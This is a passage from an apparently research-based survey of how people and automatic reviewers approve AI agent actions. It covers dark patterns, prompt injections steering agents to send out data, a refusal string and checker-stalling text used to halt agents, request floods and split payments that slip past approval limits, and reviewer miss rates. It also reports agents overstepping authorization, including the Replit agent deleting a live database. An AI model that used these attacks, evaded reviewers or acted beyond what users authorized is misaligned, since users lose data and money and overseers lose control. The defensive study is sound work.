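Participants in this study were judging the work an agent does before most approval requests. If the hiring agent had then asked to invite its top candidate to an interview, the request could have shown the correct name, address and date. The user would have approved an accurately described action that was based on a manipulated ranking.

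### Watching the agent instead of the page

A person who supervises an agent can also look at the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; later published at CHI 2026) tested whether this helps against dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by ticking a box in advance or hiding a fee.

Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and first let six agents use them alone. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns by itself and stopping to ask the user at the other five. The agents tended to take the first or easiest option, which happened to avoid some of the patterns, so Operator's success often had little to do with recognizing a trick.

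In the second part, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched a recording of Operator at work, and could let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed with what it was doing. People avoided several patterns more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. The share avoiding a harmful default setting rose from 33.3% to 80.0%, and the share avoiding a confusingly worded question rose from 45.5% to 81.8%. The paper's text reports improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

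When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask on the other five. Between 91% and 100% of its supervisors also avoided each of the 11. On the other five, where the person's judgement mattered more, avoidance ranged from 25% to 82% and averaged 54%, compared with 33% for people who did the same tasks alone. The pause therefore seems to have helped, but supervisors still fell for the design almost half the time on those five. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so these figures are rough.

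Supervisors also noticed less of what was on the page. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several admitted looking only at the product Operator selected. Supervisors avoided more dark patterns partly because they ended a task whenever Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That habit is reasonable, but it doesn't help when a page misleads the agent without making its behavior look odd.

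Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues recommend that requests show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. This would show users more than the path the agent chose, but a list written by the agent has the same weakness as a summary written by the agent. Software could record which parts of the page the agent had opened, but not whether it understood them.

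### Judging what a series of steps achieves

An approval request can describe the next step accurately and completely and still hide a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name.

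The Verifiable Action Card would probably not help here. It would show the true recipient and file, and if the user had supplied the auditor's address, there would be no reason for it to raise the risk level. The card protects users from false descriptions. This one is true but leaves out where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen that adds this history. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect in one place: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer that file to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement, but the screen leaves the user to judge whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

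The information comes from a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor notes which sources it used, and the new file inherits their history. This deliberately cautious approach can make the statement ambiguous, because a proper summary of totals starts from raw invoice rows, just as a copy of them does. The user may have to open the recorded steps to find out whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

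Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
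| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final step, from showing the log to showing the consequence, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, so organizing the facts seems to save some effort. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

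These results also give a rough idea of how the Verifiable Action Card might perform with real users. In the tests by Irshad and colleagues, agents with the card reached the harmful action in 76% of attacks. If people approved 24% of those requests, as they did with the best screen here, about 18% of attacks would succeed instead of none, which is still far below 72%. The card's warning might make people more careful, but the rarity of real attacks would probably make them less so.

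Extra caution is also harder to justify when attacks are rare. When half the requests are malicious, refusing a few more legitimate ones is a minor drawback. But if one request in 1,000 were malicious and people behaved as they did in the study, the best screen would stop only about 0.3 more attacks per 1,000 requests than the short description. Users would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take twice as long over each decision. The difference in legitimate approvals comes from only seven decisions and could be due to chance, but the calculation suggests using the best screen only for requests that already look risky.

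Software could decide some of the remaining cases without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor on 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's rules, and it detected 89.2% of them. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one small model carried out a forbidden action in 5.0% of attacks, down from 43.3%. The model still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. An approval screen based on the same monitor would miss the same violations, and a user who trusted the screen's statement might then be less suspicious than one who had seen no statement.

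The monitor can also report that it lacks the evidence to decide. When Hossain and colleagues gave it an incomplete record and had it block every such case, the model completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. They suggest sending these cases to the user instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. The user would then receive fewer requests, all of them cases the software could not settle.

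## Forced pauses and stalled agents

The more readily an agent stops at suspicious text, the more easily a stranger can stop it. Suppose an agent comparing hotels finds a guest review that looks like a prompt injection. A cautious agent pauses to ask its user what to do, and the comparison waits until the user replies. A rival hotel could have posted that review without any access to the agent, the site's systems or the user's account. An attack like this, which makes a system unusable even if it steals nothing, is called a denial of service.

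A site's owner can already refuse to serve a page to an agent, so an attacker gains little by stalling agents only on their own site. A stall does more damage when it affects someone else's page, continues after the agent leaves the site, or slows down other agents.

Stalls can look alike to a user who sees only that nothing is happening, but they need different remedies.

| Kind of stall | What has happened | What gets the agent moving again |
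|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The agent or a checker has stopped a harmless step | Someone approves the step, or the agent finds another way |
| Refusal | The model declines to continue because of something it has read | Someone removes the text that caused the refusal |
| Absent user | The pause may be justified, but nobody answers | The user returns, or the harness stops waiting |
| Slow checker | The harness is waiting for a verdict | The verdict arrives, or a time limit runs out |

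### Text that makes a model refuse

Before researchers studied forced refusals in agents, they studied them in question-answering systems. These systems look up documents and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes how one planted "blocker" document can make such a system refuse to answer a question the attacker has chosen. The stated reason may be a lack of information or a safety concern, and either could pass for an honest answer.

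*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) exploited false alarms in safety filters to block legitimate users. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) similarly used guardrails to attack document-lookup systems. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) groups such work under attacks on availability. It also studies failures subtler than a refusal, and users would presumably find these harder to notice.

Needless refusals can also occur without an attacker. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, refused harmless questions more often when the retrieved documents contained harmful text. Some mixtures of harmless and harmful documents doubled the refusal rate.

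The clearest case involving an agent relied on a string of characters that made Claude end a conversation. Anthropic had documented the string so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. Aphyr, a blogger fed up with spam from language models, put it on every page of a personal site to make Claude stop there.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) is an account by tom, an AI agent built on Claude, of how someone else used the string against it. The string appeared on tom's Wikipedia talk page, which anyone with an account can edit, and every scheduled run that fetched the page failed without an error message. The logs did show usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent had misbehaved. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because text from earlier runs still contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

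This account comes from the agent itself, but *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, which summarises an analysis by Nick Frichette, also reports that Claude kept refusing as long as the string stayed in the conversation history. Anthropic has since patched the behavior.

### Sites that stop agents on purpose

Many site owners write instructions for AI visitors. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources for instructions aimed at AI systems, and confirmed about 15,400. The sites' operators had placed 78% of them. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example in sign-up forms. Nearly 1,200, all on five hosts, were meant to make the AI stop with an error.

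Most of these instructions probably have little effect. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained a sample of them. Small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. An agent in the middle of a task might respond differently from a model writing a summary.

Signals designed to halt agents work much better, but they also halt agents doing harmless tasks. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested four kinds of signal that a site owner could use against agents doing harm, such as collecting personal data. They also gave an agent running GPT-5.2 250 harmless tasks. It completed 78.7% of them without a signal and far fewer with any of the four.

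The signal that halted the most malicious runs on GPT-5.2 (52.9%) let the harmless agent complete only 0.8% of its tasks. Even a plain legal notice reduced its success to 1.6%. The signal that interfered least with harmless work let the agent complete 48.4% of its tasks but halted just 6.1% of malicious runs. The best compromise halted 50.0% of malicious runs and let the harmless agent complete 22.0% of its tasks. Lee and colleagues made sure that agents always received the signal, so a real site would probably stop fewer runs, both malicious and harmless. All four signals also worked less well on agents whose operators had prepared them to ignore such text.

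Vandals and site owners can both use stop signals to halt an agent because the signals are only text. The text doesn't prove who wrote it, and the writer doesn't know whether the agent reading it is harvesting addresses for a scam or comparing hotels for a traveller. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses this weakness for defence by planting prompt injections in decoy services to disrupt cyberattacks run by AI. This works only while the attackers' agents remain easy to mislead. As developers make agents better at ignoring instructions on web pages, both vandals and site owners lose a way to stop them.

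Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where the most harm can occur, such as payment pages and bulk exports. This would not affect ordinary browsing, but legitimate agents would still stall at the checkout. They see these signals as a stopgap until sites have an authenticated channel for telling agents the rules.

With such a channel, a harness could limit a stop order to the site that issued it, so the agent would leave that site and continue the rest of its task. A CAPTCHA already does something similar for some visitors, since Anthropic says its own web bots won't try to bypass one. The refusal string had no such limit. It ended an unwanted visit to Aphyr's blog, but it also ended tom's entire run when he encountered it on the talk page.

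### When the checker takes too long

If the harness holds every action until a second model, the checker, has judged it, the agent can't work faster than the checker. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls text the agent fetches can exploit this by making the checker reason at great length before giving a verdict. In separate tests of checkers running on eight different models, the checkers wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual.

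In full deployments, the longest delay was 148 times the normal one. A check that usually took about five seconds took more than 12 minutes. The average delay for the same type of attack was eight times the normal one.

The effect also varied between models. In a browser test, the same text slowed a checker based on GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 and one based on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, by a factor of seven. But Zhou and colleagues say elsewhere that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, so their results leave it unclear whether a newer model would help.

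Agents that never read the hostile text were also delayed. In one setup, four agents shared a checker that handled one request at a time. After one agent read the text, its requests occupied the checker for more than 12 minutes. The other three waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

In coding projects, the text can remain after the first agent has finished, and another developer's agent would encounter it later. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that rates the risk of its own actions. They estimate that putting the text in a project's introductory file would increase the time spent on risk checks in a typical task from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The attack also made OpenHands rate ordinary actions as risky, which would cause false alarms.

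### What happens when time runs out

A time limit stops a check from running for 12 minutes, but when the limit expires, the harness must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the options on a mock online shop. An agent running GPT-4o-mini attempted ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out, while a checker reviewed each action.

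| Condition | Tasks completed | Average checking time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

When the harness failed open, the agent completed one more task under attack than it had on the clean site. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the checker's false alarms, because a timeout that lets an action through also skips a verdict that might have wrongly blocked it. But the same rule let the attacker use delay to prevent a pause. In a task where ten of the 11 steps had timed out, the agent entered payment details and placed an order. When the harness failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

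Ten tasks are too few to show which rule completes more work. Even if the two rules performed equally well, a gap as large as three versus six completed tasks would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The differences from the baseline are only one or two tasks, and the agent failed half the tasks even without an attack. The timings are also hard to reconcile because the condition without a time limit has five timeouts, and a condition with a 30-second limit averages 57.5 seconds per step. The unreviewed payment and the blocked actions are better evidence because they show directly what each rule does when a check doesn't finish.

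According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code denies an action when a check on the company's servers gives no verdict, for example because the check times out or the response ends before the result arrives. An intermediary server that cuts responses short can therefore stop the agent even when no one is attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe, which gives the agent less reason to abandon a harmless step.

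### Nobody there to answer

In unattended runs, Claude Code denies actions that need approval, unless the developer has approved them in advance or set up another way to decide. This prevents overnight waits, but the run may end without doing what the user wanted.

A checker can settle most requests before they reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 would have interrupted the user. The checker approved 713 of those and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three, so an unattended agent would have waited three times instead of 720.

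A denial also doesn't have to end the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. This matters in practice because about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

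Both companies limit how many times an agent can be denied. Claude Code asks for a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is available. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits restrain an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but an attacker who could cause enough mistaken denials would also stop the run.

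Accurate checking therefore helps keep agents running. Claude Code's checker starts with a quick filter, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions at the higher rate, and after about 5,000 at the lower one. However, the second check also raised the share of unauthorized actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52.

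### Keeping a stall small

A cost limit, such as a cap on how much a checker may write, limits expense and delay, but the harness gets no verdict if the checker hits the limit. Designers can also reduce a web page's influence over the checker. In Claude Code, both stages of the checker read only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not web pages or the agent's explanations. One stage, a quick filter, answers with a single token, so an attacker can't make its answer longer.

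A page could still affect this checker indirectly, by influencing what the agent does. The checker also can't tell whether the agent found a detail on a page or invented it, a limitation that Anthropic accepts. Zhou and colleagues tested neither Claude Code nor Codex, so their results don't show how well this design resists the attack. The results do offer some support for short answers, because a desktop checker trained to give brief verdicts resisted the hostile text. The researchers slowed it down only by also interfering with how it generated its output.

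If each agent had its own queue and a guaranteed share of the checker's capacity, a slow check would delay only the agent that caused it. But the operator would have to pay for capacity that sometimes sits idle, and the delayed agent would be no better off.

Saving the task helps when the user is away. *Auto Mode*, an independent guide to Claude Code, describes how an unattended session can pause at an action and resume later. On the clinic errand, the user could approve the download later with no harm beyond the delay. With a restaurant booking, though, the last free table may be gone by then. The harness also needs to check the details again before acting, as the Verifiable Action Card does.

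A saved task can also contain whatever caused the stall. If its history includes text that makes the model refuse, the agent will stop again as soon as it resumes, much as tom's later runs did. The harness should therefore keep a copy of the history from before the agent read the page with that text, and record the last page the agent read so that a person can find the cause. Another of tom's suggestions is to fetch pages in a separate process. If that process dies, the main agent never receives the text and can carry on.

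The most useful change to the timeout rule is to fail closed only for actions that can't be undone. In the mock shop, the agent could then have searched and filled its basket during the attack, but not paid. The attacker could still have blocked the purchase, but not got one through without review. Claude Code takes a related approach by letting file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the checker, so a slow checker can't delay them.

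The harness has to recognise irreversible actions by a fixed rule, since asking the stalled checker would bring back the delay. This is easier with named commands than with clicks in a browser. Even opening a web address can be harmful, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and Claude Code sends such requests to its checker. A browser harness that can't tell what a click will do should treat it as irreversible, even though the agent will then stall more often on unfamiliar sites.

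## How often an agent should interrupt

An agent that treats every unfamiliar click as irreversible will ask its user a lot of questions, and each one takes time and attention. Designers need a way to tell which steps are worth a question.

### A rule for when to ask

Asking pays when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, h is the chance that the person catches a harmful action when asked, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of interrupting. The left side is the average loss that a question prevents.

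Suppose a harmful action would cost $500 and an interruption costs $0.50, which is half a minute for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. If the person catches 66% of harmful actions (h), roughly the accuracy of players in the permission game, asking is worthwhile when the probability that the action is harmful (p) is above 0.15%, or about one in 660. If fatigue lowers h to 30%, the threshold rises to 0.33%. These figures are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. With h at 66%, it is 15% for a loss of $5 and 0.0015% for a loss of $50,000.

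People also refuse harmless actions. If f is the chance of such a refusal and r is the cost of correcting it, asking is worthwhile when p × h × L exceeds c + (1 − p) × f × r. If f is 10% and r is $5, the first threshold doubles to about 0.30%.

In everyday use, h may be far below 66%. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary approval prompts, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Still, if h were 5%, the threshold would be 2%, more than ten times the threshold in the first example.

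Because of this decline, each question reduces the value of later ones. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss. Asking about it is worth $1.70 if the user catches 17% of dangerous actions. If the user catches only 5%, asking is worth $0.50, no more than the interruption costs. Fifty questions about harmless steps could therefore remove the benefit of asking about a dangerous one.

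### What an attacker can change

An attacker can interfere with every part of this calculation. Making a harmful step look ordinary lowers the estimate of p that the agent or its checker uses, though the true p stays the same. In PromptFix, for instance, Comet mistook a download for a routine check. Splitting a large loss into small ones keeps L low at each step. Forced false alarms tire the person and a copied login page misleads them, and both lower h.

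The delays caused by asking can also weaken security. A slow checker can add minutes to each step, and a forced pause at night can delay a task until morning. Users who find the interruptions too burdensome may turn approvals off. Trębacz and colleagues list this among the risks of frequent prompts in Codex, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses approvals. In those sessions, users have no approval step at which to stop an attack.

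A designer can protect the estimates by basing them on facts that a page can't alter. For example, the harness can set L by the type of action, and it can add up payments over a period instead of judging each one separately.

### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as with Operator's prompt injection monitor. Suppose one step in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless steps. Only about one in 100 of its alarms will be real.

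Such a detector can still be useful. With a loss of $500 and an h of 66%, asking at a random step is worth about three cents. After an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 0.01% to about 1%, so asking is worth more than $3. The agent should then ask the user, even though the question will nearly always be unnecessary.

False alarms wear down the user's attention. Asking after an alarm is no longer worthwhile once h falls below about 10%, and for Anthropic's testers it was already at 5% after 50 prompts. An agent that takes 50 steps per task would raise about one false alarm every two tasks. Attention may recover between sessions, but a user could easily see a hundred false alarms before a real alarm.

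Reducing false alarms would therefore help much more than improving recall. If the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless steps instead of 1%, about one alarm in 11 would be real. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

### Checks that save time

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, presents a more detailed model of when to ask. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. The participants mostly checked the work only at the end, and seven were unhappy with this. When the result was wrong, they usually searched the agent's history for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps.

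The model gives each of these parts a duration and each of the agent's steps a probability of being right. The expected time from one checkpoint to the end of the task is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the work at the next checkpoint
- the chance that everything up to there is right, times the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step where the first error could be, its chance times the time to find the error, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish the task

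An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the total work of confirming and repairing. Less frequent checks mean fewer confirmations, but an error is more likely to have occurred by each check and is harder to repair. In a 12-step image-editing task where each step is right 91% of the time, the chance that no step has gone wrong is 69% after four steps and 32% after all 12.

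The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, with checks either at the points the model selected or only at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

This model suits an agent that makes frequent mistakes that can be fixed. It counts only time, so it measures the harm of an email to the wrong person as the seconds needed to redo the step. It also lets the agent act before the user checks, which is too late if the action is a payment. Zhou, Roy and colleagues assume that a check shows whether the work so far is right, but people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials in their first study. The model doesn't account for fatigue or attackers.

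The algorithm would also be a poor guide to where attacks will occur. It spaces its checks according to how often steps fail, which in the experiment was between 7% and 12.5% of the time, but a hostile page can appear at a step that has always gone well. The researchers suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's record.

### Simulating a tired user

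*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests approval systems in simulations that include both fatigue and an attacker. In these simulations, the attacker controls every action the agent takes and every word it writes. A hostile web page would have to mislead an agent very thoroughly to gain that much control.

The simulations used simulated users instead of people. One reads only the prominent parts of a request, such as the recipient and amount, and compares them with the task. It misses each kind of difference with a fixed probability, for example 20% for a changed name in an email address and 5% for a plainly different domain. Another approves 30% of requests without reading them, and a third believes whatever the agent writes. To represent fatigue, the researchers made each request in a ten-task session increase the chance that the user would approve the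 next. They chose all these probabilities themselves rather than measuring them in people.

At the middle fatigue setting, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when no action needed approval and in 35% when every action did, so asking about everything stopped fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate slightly further, to 31%. Most of those successes (25 of the 31 percentage points) came from actions that the policy allowed without asking the user, who wrongly approved few attacks.

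The ranking of the policies changed with the fatigue settings, so the gap between 31% and 35% is not good evidence for asking selectively. The result does show that a designer can't judge a policy by the number of requests alone, because a policy that asks rarely has to ask about the right actions.

### Floods of requests

In another simulation, the agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, the attack always succeeded. Kodathala and colleagues then allowed only one open request at a time and six calls a minute, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

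Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. A user who misses one harmful request in five has about a 99.9% chance of approving at least one out of 30, and a 49% chance of approving at least one out of three. To bring the 49% below 5%, the user would have to miss fewer than one harmful request in 59. Locking the agent out after a single refusal would reduce the 49% to 20%, but one mistaken refusal would then stop an honest agent.

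Common software for building agents has no such limits by default. None of the seven approval systems that the researchers could test for floods of requests limited the number within a run. In five, the model could raise 20 requests in a single turn. A developer can add limits, but has to know they are missing.

A limit on each action can fail in a similar way. When the agent made ten payments of $50 instead of one of $500, the attack always succeeded if the policy only checked each payment separately, but never if the policy also limited the total.

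### What approval covers

The same paper examines whether the action that runs is the one the user approved. In four of the eight systems where this could be tested, someone with access to the paused run or its history, or software that ran later, could change the action after approval. To prevent this, the paper proposes handling approvals in a separate gateway. The gateway builds the request from the actual action, the user signs it with a passkey on a phone, and the gateway runs only the signed version. This design stopped every simulated attempt to change or reuse an approval.

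The gateway's request also helped against an agent that lied about its action, but only if the user read it. Attack success fell from 54% to 3% when a simulated user compared the details in the request with the task. It stayed at 54% when the simulated user believed the agent's explanation, which the gateway showed below the details. Removing the explanation reduced attack success for that user to 5%.

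Using a phone instead of a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. That was almost inevitable, because no simulation let the attacker control the computer's display. A phone may still be worthwhile for users worried about malware on the computer.

### Letting a second model answer

The best argument for having a second model review the agent's actions is that software doesn't get tired. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that did this among the 21 they studied. Of those, 15 asked for approval, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules. They concluded that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

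The count of zero was doubtful even then, because Claude Code was among the products surveyed and Anthropic announced an automatic reviewer for it as a research preview in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

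The broader conclusion has held up better, because both products still combine the reviewer with fixed limits and sometimes ask the user. In Codex, for instance, OpenAI says a request to control another app on the computer still goes to the user. But a model now decides on most of the other actions that once needed a person's approval.

Both companies have published error rates. The outside results come from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which replayed actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

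| Test | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Company's test: ordinary actions blocked | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Company's test: overeager actions missed | 9.7%, synthetic cases | 17%, 52 real cases |
| Company's test: attacks or leaks missed | 0.7% of prompt injections | 5.7% of attempts to send data out |
| Outside test: unauthorized actions missed | 92% of 84 | 67% of 24 |
| Outside test, with the user's authorization spelled out | 20–26% | 8% |

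The companies tested different cases, so their figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only three kinds of attack. The rate was 9.8% when the company included others, such as deletions, though it considers most of those extra misses too minor to block. The outside figures for Claude Code are rough because they rest on 24 actions. Another comparison in the same paper starts from ten misses among the 24, which would be 42%.

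The high miss rates in the outside test fit Anthropic's own account of its reviewer's mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues had predicted this weakness and doubted that a better model could fully fix it.

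The outside test supports them. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company reduced misses for Claude Code but not for Codex. Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, and the product blocks any action without one. A clear statement of what the user had authorized reduced both misses and false alarms, but someone still has to write that statement, or at least confirm it.

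Kodathala and colleagues also found that a reviewer needs to see details of the action itself. When 15 language models judged a set of harmful requests, they caught 30% with only the agent's description and 98% with details taken from the action. With those details, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Without the refusals caused by that text, the rate would have been about 2%.

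### Comparing the reviewer with people

Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and caught only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. Asking people as inattentive as these testers to approve commands on top of an automatic review would interrupt them often and bring almost no benefit.

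A careful person might do much better on a command that matters. Anthropic has an interest in making auto mode look safe, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also reports that, among sessions that had already set off its safety checks, serious harm the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer caused the difference, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

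A test of prompt injection gives a clearer estimate of what review adds. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each combination of model and settings. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded without review, so the models were already resisting nearly all the attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so comparing settings within each product is more useful than comparing companies.

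Automatic review is also cheap. If a check cost a tenth of a cent and caught 89% of harmful actions that would each lose $500, it would break even with only one harmful action in 445,000. Harmful actions would have to be far more common for a person's approval, at $0.50, to break even. The main risk is that users stop watching because they believe the reviewer is enough. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is no guarantee, and their testers found ways to mislead it.

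### Sandboxes

A sandbox can remove most requests. Of the 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. But a harmful action inside the sandbox can still go unnoticed. For example, an agent could leave a fault in a program that does damage only when someone uses the program elsewhere.

Sandboxes help less with the web. A purchase or an email takes effect outside the sandbox, so a stricter sandbox either blocks the task or makes the agent ask for approval again. Anthropic also notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

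### Approving a whole plan

A person can approve a plan once instead of approving every step. Users of Claude Code seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single actions are probably harmless. It still suggests that people have more input to give on an agent's plan than on a particular command.

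The weakness is that users approve the plan before the agent has read the pages it will visit. A plan to "fetch the test results from the clinic" is sensible, but it covers a malicious download as well as a real one. If a page later misleads the agent, the agent already has the user's general permission.

An approved plan could still help the automatic reviewer by stating which sites the agent may visit, which files it may send and how much it may spend. This would give the reviewer the clear authorization that improved results in the outside test. The harness would need to keep the approved plan unchanged and ask for approval again before the agent departs from it.

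### Standing permissions

Users can also tell an agent to stop asking about a type of action, which works well when the permission is narrow. For example, OpenAI recommends allowing a specific command that runs a project's tests instead of every command that starts with "python", since those commands could do almost anything. But Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule for running commands without approval, often one that covered a general-purpose language such as Python. Auto mode ignores those broad rules so that the commands still go to its reviewer.

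A standing permission extends one careless approval to many later actions. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an attacker tried to reach a new recipient after the user had received an offer to allow similar emails. With a user who read the main details, the offer reduced the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero, because the permission covered only the original recipient. With a user who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the offer raised the success rate from 30% to 70%.

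Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues note that each "always allow" widens what an agent can do, and they found no product with a principled way to narrow it again. They link a broad permission to a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during development work.

One remedy is to choose a new set of permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that do this. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out at least one needed permission in 11% of tasks, and RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model trained for the job, did so in 21%. In those tasks, the agent would have to ask the user or fail. The smaller model also granted some permissions that tasks did not need, so it only partly solved the original problem.

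An attacker may try to supply the permission too, through a settings file in a shared project. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings turn on auto mode, and if they are set to turn approvals off, it starts the session in manual mode.

### Watching and undoing

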